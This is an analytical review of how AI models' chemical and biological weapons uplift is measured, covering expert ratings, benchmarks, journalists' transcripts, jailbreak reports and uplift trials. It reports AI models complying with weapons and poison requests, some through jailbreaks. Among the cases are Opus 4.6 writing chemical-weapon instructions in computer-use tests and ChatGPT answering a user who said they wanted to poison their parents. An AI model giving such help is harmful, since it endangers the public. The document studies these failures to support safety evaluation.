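The model could make many errors and still be rated highly. Anthropic found that its scientific performance depended on the user's expertise, so a specialist who corrected its mistakes could end up with specialist-level help. The rating would then describe the model and the specialist working together. Someone with less training would get the same mistakes and not correct them.

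The three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 in September disagreed about its uplift, and the two who rated it highly thought it was about as useful as Mythos 5. With only three raters, replacing one could change the overall result. Anthropic says no expert has yet scored any of its models at the level of a world-leading expert.

### Help with chemical weapons in computer-use tests

The 2026 exercises used helpful-only models, so they don't show whether a model with its safety training intact would answer. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did in one kind of test. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report states that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were both more open to misuse when they operated a computer through a graphical interface, including cases of "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development".

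The system card for Opus 4.6 describes automated tests in which Anthropic had another AI model give Opus 4.6 a simulated computer with ordinary applications and try to draw out harmful behaviour. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. Some kinds of misuse in these tests were rare or absent when the model only exchanged text, and Anthropic concluded that its standard training is probably less effective when a model operates a computer.

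Anthropic describes the help as small in one account and the instructions as detailed in the other. Both descriptions could be fair, because detailed instructions add little if the same information is easy to find. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference or describe any check of the instructions by a chemist. The case therefore shows that the model answered, but not that the answer was correct or complete.

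The tests don't establish how often this happens. They were a small pilot, separate from the company's main audit of about 2,400 simulated investigations per model, and Anthropic gives no rate. The assessment also left out safeguards outside the model, so a classifier might have blocked the same answer in a public product.

Reviewers who read the worst transcripts from the company's behavioural audits also found rare cases in which Opus 4.6 gave significant help with explosives or illegal drugs. An average score can hide such cases. Anthropic gives the example of two imaginary models that might get similar middling scores for cooperating with misuse, though one gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time and the other always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

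### What a knowledge benchmark can show

Many developers start with a multiple-choice test, which is much cheaper than expert sessions. The WMDP benchmark includes the biosecurity questions used in Anthropic's jailbreak study and a set on hazardous chemistry called WMDP-Chem.

WMDP-Chem tests whether a model recognises correct statements about hazardous chemistry. It is most useful for comparing versions of the same model, as FAR.AI did with hazardous chemistry questions before and after removing refusals. Developers can also use such a test to check whether they have deleted dangerous knowledge from a model. A low score is some reassurance, provided the model was trying to answer rather than refusing.

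As with the virology test, a high score is much harder to interpret. A model that answers nine out of ten questions correctly could still fail to design a working route, because one impossible reaction in a ten-reaction route means no product. Separate questions also can't test whether a model keeps its quantities consistent from one step to the next, and Mythos 5 often lost track of earlier constraints in long sessions. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the user could purify the product, make more of it or handle it safely.

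Anthropic's test of ordinary organic chemistry comes closer to the task. Models must design multistep routes, predict reaction products and work out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. Expert chemists recently helped make the test harder.

| Model | Score on Anthropic's organic chemistry test |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 69.2% |
| Opus 5 | 65.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% |
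| Sonnet 5 | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2% |

Drug developers use these skills legitimately every day. The test gives one overall score, so readers can't tell how many of the routes were right. Models could run code during the test, which may have helped them avoid some of the arithmetic and notation errors that the chemists saw in June. Mythos 5.1 scored about five points higher than Mythos 5, yet the two chemists who rated it most highly thought it gave no more uplift. A gain in general chemistry doesn't necessarily make a model more useful for a whole project.

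### Where the chemical record is thinner

There is much less public evidence about chemistry than about biology, even from the company that publishes the most detail. Anthropic's four system cards for its leading models of 2026 describe the following safety tests:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Two uplift trials, expert sessions, automated tests | None run by Anthropic, which relied on partners |
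| Mythos Preview (April) | Two uplift trials, sessions with more than a dozen experts, four automated tests | Sessions with two experts |
| Mythos 5 (June) | A trial with five teams, expert sessions, a planning exercise, five automated tests | A trial with ten chemists, expert sessions |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Expert sessions, a planning exercise, five automated tests | Expert sessions, with ratings from three chemists |

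None of the automated tests in the table covers chemistry. Progress in chemistry is therefore hard to track from one model to the next, because the comparison relies on experts, and different experts may score differently. The April card reports in a single sentence that the two chemists' findings mirrored the biologists'. The biologists had found the model good at summarising published work and weak at new ideas.

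Anthropic puts biology first because a pathogen could start a pandemic. It thinks chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a comparable catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. This is a reason to spend more on biological tests, but not evidence that models are worse at chemistry. In June, the chemists rated Mythos 5 above the biologists' median rating.

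The focus on catastrophe also limits what the chemical tests cover. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked experts to consider chemical attacks worse than the deadliest known terrorist attacks, with more than 3,000 casualties. A model that couldn't help with an attack on that scale might still help with a smaller one.

Other companies often report biological and chemical risk together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in a single category for biological and chemical risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemistry in the same section as biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also uses joint thresholds, and recently judged that Opus 5.5 falls below the higher one. Readers can't tell from a joint rating how much of the evidence concerned chemistry.

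The available details tend to cover biology more than chemistry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists four benchmarks for one developer's chemical and biological tests, and only WMDP-Chem covers chemistry. It also notes that Meta mentioned expert-designed weapons tests for its Llama 4 models without disclosing their methods or scope. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that its newer model very reliably refuses hazardous chemistry and biology work in tests. That result measures the safeguard and doesn't show how good the model's answers would be without it.

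The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, urges Anthropic to expand its tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. In biology, SecureBio has already had some model-written protocols carried out in a laboratory. Chemists could do the same with model-written routes to harmless products and measure the yield and purity. This would test the steps that written plans leave unproven, without anyone making a weapon.

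## Transcripts judged by experts

Nobody can responsibly test a plan for a biological weapon by carrying it out, so researchers and journalists ask specialists to read it instead. A good specialist can notice a missing step, which automatic graders do badly, so these readings are the main public evidence on whether hazardous answers are complete. Most published cases concern biology, and most became public through journalists.

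### The White House demonstration

In spring 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a box to a White House briefing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The Bloomberg podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the visit to April.

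Accounts differ on which chatbot was involved. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT asked ChatGPT for help, received accurate instructions and filled the tubes. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024) quotes Bloomberg's article, which says that Claude suggested the pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials. According to that article, Casagrande then asked Esvelt to order them. Both chatbots may have played a part. None of these accounts mentions a jailbreak or an independent expert who checked the recipe.

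Anthropic, whose model Casagrande had been testing, allowed the briefing. The materials arrived, so the advice on buying them was good enough to use. But making them infectious would have taken skilled laboratory work, and nobody tried the rest of the recipe. Chemjobber, a chemist who blogs under that name, thought Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. That goes too far, because choosing and obtaining the right materials is a real step towards a weapon. It is an early step, though, and doesn't show that the rest of the recipe would work.

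Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had also tested the models more systematically. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, described the work to a US Senate forum that December. Gryphon staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology wrote several dozen questions about the whole route to a weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

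A model can do that well and still almost never produce a complete plan. Suppose a project depends on ten answers, and the model gets each one right half the time, with independent errors. Someone who asks each question once has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten right answers. Someone who asks each question ten times has a 99% chance of getting at least one right answer to every question:

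(1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

That person still has to pick the right answers out of 100, which is much harder for a novice than for a virologist.

Casagrande thought the models of 2023 might make too many errors to support a scientific project with many steps, but expected this to change within a year or so. Gryphon had put more than a dozen questions to the models 10,000 times, including to versions that simulated model performance from several months or a year earlier. Those versions did significantly worse. The statement gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

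### Correct steps that don't fit together

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) described hundreds of answers about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its reporters used one simple jailbreak on four OpenAI models. The two open-weight gpt-oss models gave clear instructions in 243 of 250 attempts. The jailbreak also worked 93% of the time on o4-mini and 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini. It failed on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok.

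GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model, refused all 20 requests, but that is a small sample. A model that complied with 14% of requests would still refuse 20 in a row about 5% of the time. ChatGPT also switched users to GPT-5-mini when they reached a usage limit, which for free users was ten messages in five hours. An ordinary user could end up with the more easily tricked model without choosing it.

These rates show how often the models answered. To assess the content, NBC News asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, to review ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many individual steps appeared correct, and some were technically advanced. But the steps seemed to come from different sources, and Batalis thought they were unlikely to work as complete instructions.

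A cake can fail in the same way. One recipe uses self-raising flour and no baking powder, while another uses plain flour and baking powder. Someone who takes the flour from the second recipe and everything else from the first gets a flat cake, although every line comes from a recipe that works. Checking the lines one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reader has to know that the first recipe relied on its flour to make the cake rise.

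Batalis read only ten answers, all from one model. The jailbreak may have caused some of the confusion, and retraining the model to remove its refusals might produce more coherent instructions. But the verdict fits the reassuring conclusion that OpenAI's own advisers reached about the model.

OpenAI told NBC News that such requests break its rules, that it keeps refining its models, and that it runs events where outsiders look for weaknesses. Google and Anthropic, whose models had refused, pointed to their layers of protection. In their published replies, none of the companies addressed whether the answers were correct.

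The New York Times reports that a scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, for a step-by-step protocol for making a dangerous virus, and that it produced 8,000 words. The article mentions no jailbreak. The scientist, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of professional reprisal, judged that the protocol was not entirely accurate but could still significantly help a malicious person. Google said its newest models would no longer answer that request.

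Batalis considered whether the instructions would work as written, while the Midwestern scientist considered whether they would help, so their verdicts are less opposed than they sound. A flawed protocol can help someone who can repair it. By either account, the person following the instructions would have had to correct something the model got wrong or supply something it left out.

### What the public products told testers and users

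The Midwestern scientist's protocol appeared in an investigation that drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations. Experts whom AI companies had enlisted to test their products shared these conversations with the newspaper, and some involved publicly available models. Esvelt sometimes assumed a role but often asked as a scientist exploring virology, so he didn't always need a disguise. When the reporters tried a standard jailbreak themselves, ChatGPT discussed details of the virus from the White House demonstration.

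The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Neither comment shows that a plan was complete, and it isn't clear from the article what any of the other five thought of the transcripts.

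OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. They also answered some of the examples separately:

- Google's biology experts reviewed Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model and concluded that the information was public and not harmful.
- Esvelt thought a biologist could fairly easily adapt one of Claude's answers to hurt people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed, and distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need in order to act.
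- ChatGPT refused one of Esvelt's requests because the result would be too easy to misuse, then did much the same calculation for a harmless material. OpenAI said the example didn't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

Neither side has published the full conversations, so outsiders can't easily check Esvelt's judgements or the companies'. Both sides also have interests in the matter. The companies are defending their products. Esvelt has warned about the dangers of synthetic biology for years and has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The article discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

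The New York Times reporters also found that a stricter safeguard on a new model may not cover older ones. When they asked Claude about a threat to agriculture, it refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which discussed the subject in detail. Sanderford said the switch was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information, which may be true on average despite this exception.

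People who weren't testing the models also got answers. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and, according to people familiar with the matter, judged some of them "deadly accurate".

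At least one user seems to have needed no jailbreak. *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술* (김, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes someone who told ChatGPT in early 2026 that they wanted a poison to kill their parents, and received detailed instructions. The published summaries don't explain how the other users phrased their requests. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI executives reportedly told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. A model trained to refuse less often might answer some dangerous requests even when the user states them plainly.

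OpenAI employees said that even high school biology students could follow some of the guides. A guide can be easy to follow and still be wrong, and the summaries don't establish whether the experts found those same guides accurate.

The experts' reported verdict also covers only "some" of ChatGPT's answers. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) goes further, describing the answers in general as detailed and workable. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. If most of the accurate answers did too, they are weak evidence that ChatGPT could guide someone through the longer and more delicate work of making a biological weapon.

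OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It banned the users but did not notify the authorities, which the law doesn't require. It said it refers cases to the police when it considers the danger credible. In the published summaries, the company doesn't dispute that some of the answers were accurate.

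According to The Decoder, OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn. In a small test by NBC News, GPT-5 refused every request. Both accounts could be right, since ChatGPT also used weaker models and its users would have phrased requests in far more ways than the reporters did.

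### Judging a novice's chances and a biologist's

Experts who read the same transcript can disagree about the danger because they imagine different people using it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, told The New York Times that viruses are as complex as the finest clocks, and doubted that an amateur could take apart and reassemble a Swiss watch. However, Palacios worried about experienced people using AI.

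Kuhn's view is compatible with this. A trained biologist may already know how to produce a virus but not how to turn it into a weapon, and Kuhn regards weaponization as a major problem for experienced attackers. A transcript that covers only weaponization could be useless to an amateur but valuable to the biologist. Casagrande had drawn a similar distinction in 2023, saying that the models could help experienced scientists with topics outside their formal training, and could help people with less training choose and obtain a pathogen and deal with laboratory problems.

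Whether a transcript is complete therefore depends on how much its reader already knows. When a company says that a transcript lacks the detail needed to cause harm and a scientist says that it would help a malicious person, the company may be thinking of a beginner and the scientist of someone with expertise like their own.

Some of the disagreement is about how much an answer adds, even if it is correct and complete. Batalis and Google's reviewers point out that much of the material is already public. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio acknowledged to NBC News that carrying out a biological attack remains a major challenge, but thought that an endlessly patient expert is still more useful than none. His view is consistent with all the facts in Batalis's review.

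Interviewers could reduce this confusion by asking each expert about the same imagined user, such as a first-year biology student or a virologist with ten years' experience. Anthropic's specialists came closer to this by giving separate scores for feasibility and uplift. In the newspaper investigations, the reader often gets a single quotation and has to guess which user the expert had in mind.

### A bypass without an accuracy check

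Some reports show only that a model answered. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), bdnews24's account of a BBC story, describes tests by Mindgard, a company that looks for security weaknesses in AI systems. In July 2026, Mindgard used a jailbreak to get advice on biological weapons and assassinations from two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm.

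Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said a jailbroken Kimi would offer unprompted recommendations on other harmful topics and become "inventive and creative". This is evidence that the safeguards failed badly, but not that the advice was correct, since an inventive answer about biology may be made up. The account mentions no biologist who read the answers. Mindgard also sells this kind of testing, which is a reason to want an independent check.

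Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, and it began an internal review. Mindgard had emailed the company on 27 July and again a week later, but heard back only after the BBC contacted Moonshot in September. Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That reply and Mindgard's finding are both about whether the models answer, and they could both be true, since a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still answer when a good jailbreak is used.

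A model can be willing to help with an attack but unable to do it, so accuracy needs a separate check. The related model Kimi K3 was willing but unable in NIST's Chrome tests, though Kimi may be better or worse at biology.

Mindgard also believed that attackers could use a compromised Kimi K2.6 to run code on the computers that host it and to connect to the internet from there. This would be easier to settle than the quality of the biological advice, because someone with permission could test it directly. To assess the biological advice, specialists would have to read whole answers, including the dull ones, and look for missing steps as well as false ones. The jailbreak matters less than it would for a closed model, because Kimi is open-weight.

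### How much an expert reading can establish

The cases differ in who chose the questions, who judged the answers and how many answers the experts read.

| Case | Who asked | Jailbreak | Who judged | Answers read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House demonstration, 2023 | Esvelt, Casagrande or both | Not reported | No independent judge reported | Not reported |
| NBC News, 2025 | Reporters | Yes | Batalis | 10 |
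| The 8,000-word protocol, 2026 | An anonymous scientist | None reported | The same scientist | 1 |
| Other New York Times transcripts, 2026 | Mainly scientists who test models | Sometimes | Seven experts | More than a dozen |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | ChatGPT users | Apparently not needed by at least one | Unnamed experts | Not reported |
| Kimi, 2026 | Mindgard | Yes | No expert judge reported | Not reported |

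Most of the transcripts reached the experts because somebody had already found them alarming. The New York Times article doesn't give the total number of conversations, so the ones it includes could be most of what the scientists tried or one in a hundred. Esvelt also held back the conversations that seemed most dangerous, so readers see neither the failures nor what may be the worst successes.

A single accurate and complete answer would prove that a model can produce one, however many failures came before it. But a few selected transcripts aren't enough to work out how often a model is right, or whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. NBC News counted its attempts, but only to measure how often the jailbreak worked.

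None of the published accounts describes blind review. The experts apparently knew they were reading a chatbot's answers to dangerous requests, which could have made them more alarmed or more dismissive. Researchers could test readers' judgement on harmless experiments by mixing model-written protocols with ones that a laboratory has already carried out, adding copies with deliberate mistakes, and hiding which is which. A reader who approved half of the faulty copies would be a poor judge of whether a dangerous protocol was complete.

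Even good specialists would probably miss some mistakes, as the virologists' low scores on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest. If several specialists read the same answer separately, their disagreements would show which steps most need testing.

Journalists and companies have good reasons to withhold the transcripts. Without helping an attacker, they could still publish the number of conversations, how the reviewers chose which ones to read, and how many answers each expert considered correct or complete.

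## Whether people do better with the model's help

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who are given the model with those who aren't. An expert who reads a transcript can only estimate how much it would help someone.

### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners knit a sock. They recruit 40 people who have never knitted and randomly assign each to one of two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the chatbot. The assignment is random because, if people chose their own group, the keener ones might pick the chatbot, and they would have knitted better socks anyway. The internet-only group shows how well beginners do without the chatbot, since many learn to knit from free videos. A judge who doesn't know who made each sock then decides which are wearable, so the judge's opinion of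 chatbots can't affect the result.

If 12 of the 20 people with the chatbot succeed, compared with eight of the 20 without it, the chatbot group's success rate is 1.5 times as high, but a few gifted knitters could explain the difference. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in about 95% of trials. Here it runs from about 0.8 to 2.9, so the chatbot might have slightly lowered the beginners' success rate or nearly tripled it. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.2 and 1.8.

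A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. A trial may find no significant difference because it was too small to detect a real benefit, so such a result doesn't show that the model is useless.

In trials about weapons, volunteers write plans, answer questions or do laboratory work with harmless materials. These trials don't test whether the written work would succeed in practice, and the laboratory tasks leave out anything specific to a weapon.

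### The first trials

In RAND's 2024 exercise, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, write that the viability of the plans didn't differ significantly between the two groups. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the exercise could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models also dated from summer 2023, and their safeguards hindered the participants.

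OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 was larger, with 50 experts and 50 students. With the model, the experts' average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the students' was 0.25 points higher. OpenAI compared many outcomes, which makes a large difference by chance more likely, and the gains weren't statistically significant after it corrected for this. An Anthropic trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift either.

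Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a different result from trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and people with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Plans written with the Claude 4 models also contained substantially fewer critical failures.

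Gupta and colleagues report that each group had only eight to ten people, so one or two unusually able participants could have changed the ratios substantially. But the stronger model helped more than the weaker one, as we would expect if the effect were real.

Anthropic attributes the contrast with the 2023 experiment to models having become much better. That is probably part of the reason, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards, and the two studies used different graders and rubrics. Their results can't show how much of the change came from better models.

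### Novices answering questions at a computer

Two studies published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. Both gave leading models from mid-2025 to novices, meaning people without specialist training in the field.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices hard problems from eight collections of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with models and working without them. The other 47, who had a background in science or engineering and could program, did longer coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models.

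The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is actually a ratio of odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without a model were right about 5% of the time, which gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and converting back to accuracy gives:

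0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 0.18

Zhang and colleagues put novices' accuracy with models at just over 17%, about three and a half times the accuracy without them. That is a large gain, but the novices still got more than four-fifths of the problems wrong.

With models, the novices' score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the virologists' 22%. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time.

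The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Many novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Someone who can't judge the answers may reject a correct one. Participants with models were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

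Models gave no measurable benefit on one long virology task. Participants scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, which left little for a model to add. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the task is a poor test of that idea.

The study's other much-quoted figure is that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, which the researchers had left on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder novices. But the figure comes from an automated reading of participants' written comments, which counted anyone who never mentioned safeguards as having had no trouble. Many of the questions also concern routine science, which a model has little reason to refuse. The figure is good evidence that models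 discuss dual-use biology freely, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond if a person openly asked for a weapon.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The other February study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with all AI tools blocked.

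The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though all the materials were harmless and the tasks were separate from one another. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols, and the participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They handed in samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them.

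The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
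| Measuring an amount of RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure, but so few people succeeded that the result is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it about two and a half times.

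Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. Their pilot work suggested that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. With the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% against 63%, with a p-value of 0.025. However, the researchers tested five tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If the tests were independent and models made no difference, at least one of the five would reach that level by luck about 12% of the time:

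1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12

The model group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. In a pooled analysis of all five tasks, which they had not planned in advance, they estimated that models would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, and the estimate makes a threefold gain unlikely.

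Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models came to think the models helped them less, while those without models became surer that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The weak result surprised most forecasters. Experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had expected 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

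### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

A later review of the participants' chats and notebooks makes it less certain that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, which many people thought the laboratory result had proved.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of one decision in the DNA task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and how, which takes no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original paper counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

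According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 had a design that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The hands-on part therefore had a success rate of up to 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

If all 60 had started from a workable design and had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task:

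60 × 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 25

That would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who chose well may also have been better at lab work.

The participants' chats suggest that some of the bad designs came from the models. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those mistakes were in the advice itself and did not depend on anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

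Some of the manual work was also easier than expected. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, even though this requires sterile technique and judging the cells' health by eye. Anthropic saw something similar in 2024, when eight people tried basic laboratory protocols. All of them did surprisingly well, and the model made no visible difference.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The results for growing cells support their argument, but the results for the harder tasks support it less, since fewer than one in five people in either group assembled the DNA or produced the virus. Participants also did not have to equip a laboratory or obtain materials, as someone acting alone would.

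### Why both February results can be true

Participants in the computer-based study only had to submit answers, while those in the laboratory also had to act on them, often over several days. The main laboratory measure also required success at three separate tasks. A large gain on written questions is therefore unlikely to carry over in full to the laboratory.

In both studies, novices got less out of the models than the models could provide. On the molecular biology questions, they scored about half as high as the models did alone. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, even though a virologist would show a colleague a photograph of struggling cells. But people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more weren't significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, so using the models more might not have been enough.

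The participants also differed. Some people in the computer-based study had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, while the laboratory participants had a four-hour introduction.

Chance probably explains only part of the gap between the two studies. If novices start at 5% accuracy, the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval is about 2.4 times as many correct answers, while the high end of Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is 2.62 times as many successes. The two ranges barely overlap, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ in kind. Chance matters more for the main laboratory result, where one more success in the model group would have made the two groups nearly equal.

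Both studies used models of much the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models' age can't explain the difference. Their age does limit how far either study's results apply to models released since.

### Plans for four kinds of weapon

A team at Amazon ran a much larger planning trial (Gupta et al., July 2026). Each of the 527 non-experts wrote an attack plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario that the researchers had set. Participants in all but the nuclear scenario needed to have taken at least one relevant college course, because the researchers thought people with no training couldn't act on a model's advice.

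One group wrote plans with an unreleased model, and another had only ordinary internet search. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether the writer had used a model. Facilitators removed phrases that would have revealed this.

The model counted as giving material uplift only if at least one score improved significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed no material uplift, and the chemical plans improved only in their non-scientific parts, and only when people revised them.

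The revision results probably overstate how much the model helped. Someone who spends four more hours on a plan will usually improve it, with or without help, and the internet-only group didn't come back for a second day. A group that revised its plans without the model would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra time.

The trial also shows why an expert's praise for an answer doesn't establish uplift. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, but the scientific quality of the plans was not materially better than with the internet alone. They gave the instruction that rating in 19% of the biology cases.

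Amazon tested its own model. Before release, it added training and filters aimed at the radiological problem, and it reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon repeated the tests.

### Trials with safeguards on and off

If a trial of a safeguarded model finds no uplift, the model may have been useless, or it may have refused.

| Trial | People | What they did | Safeguards | Result |
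|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Wrote attack plans | On | No significant difference |
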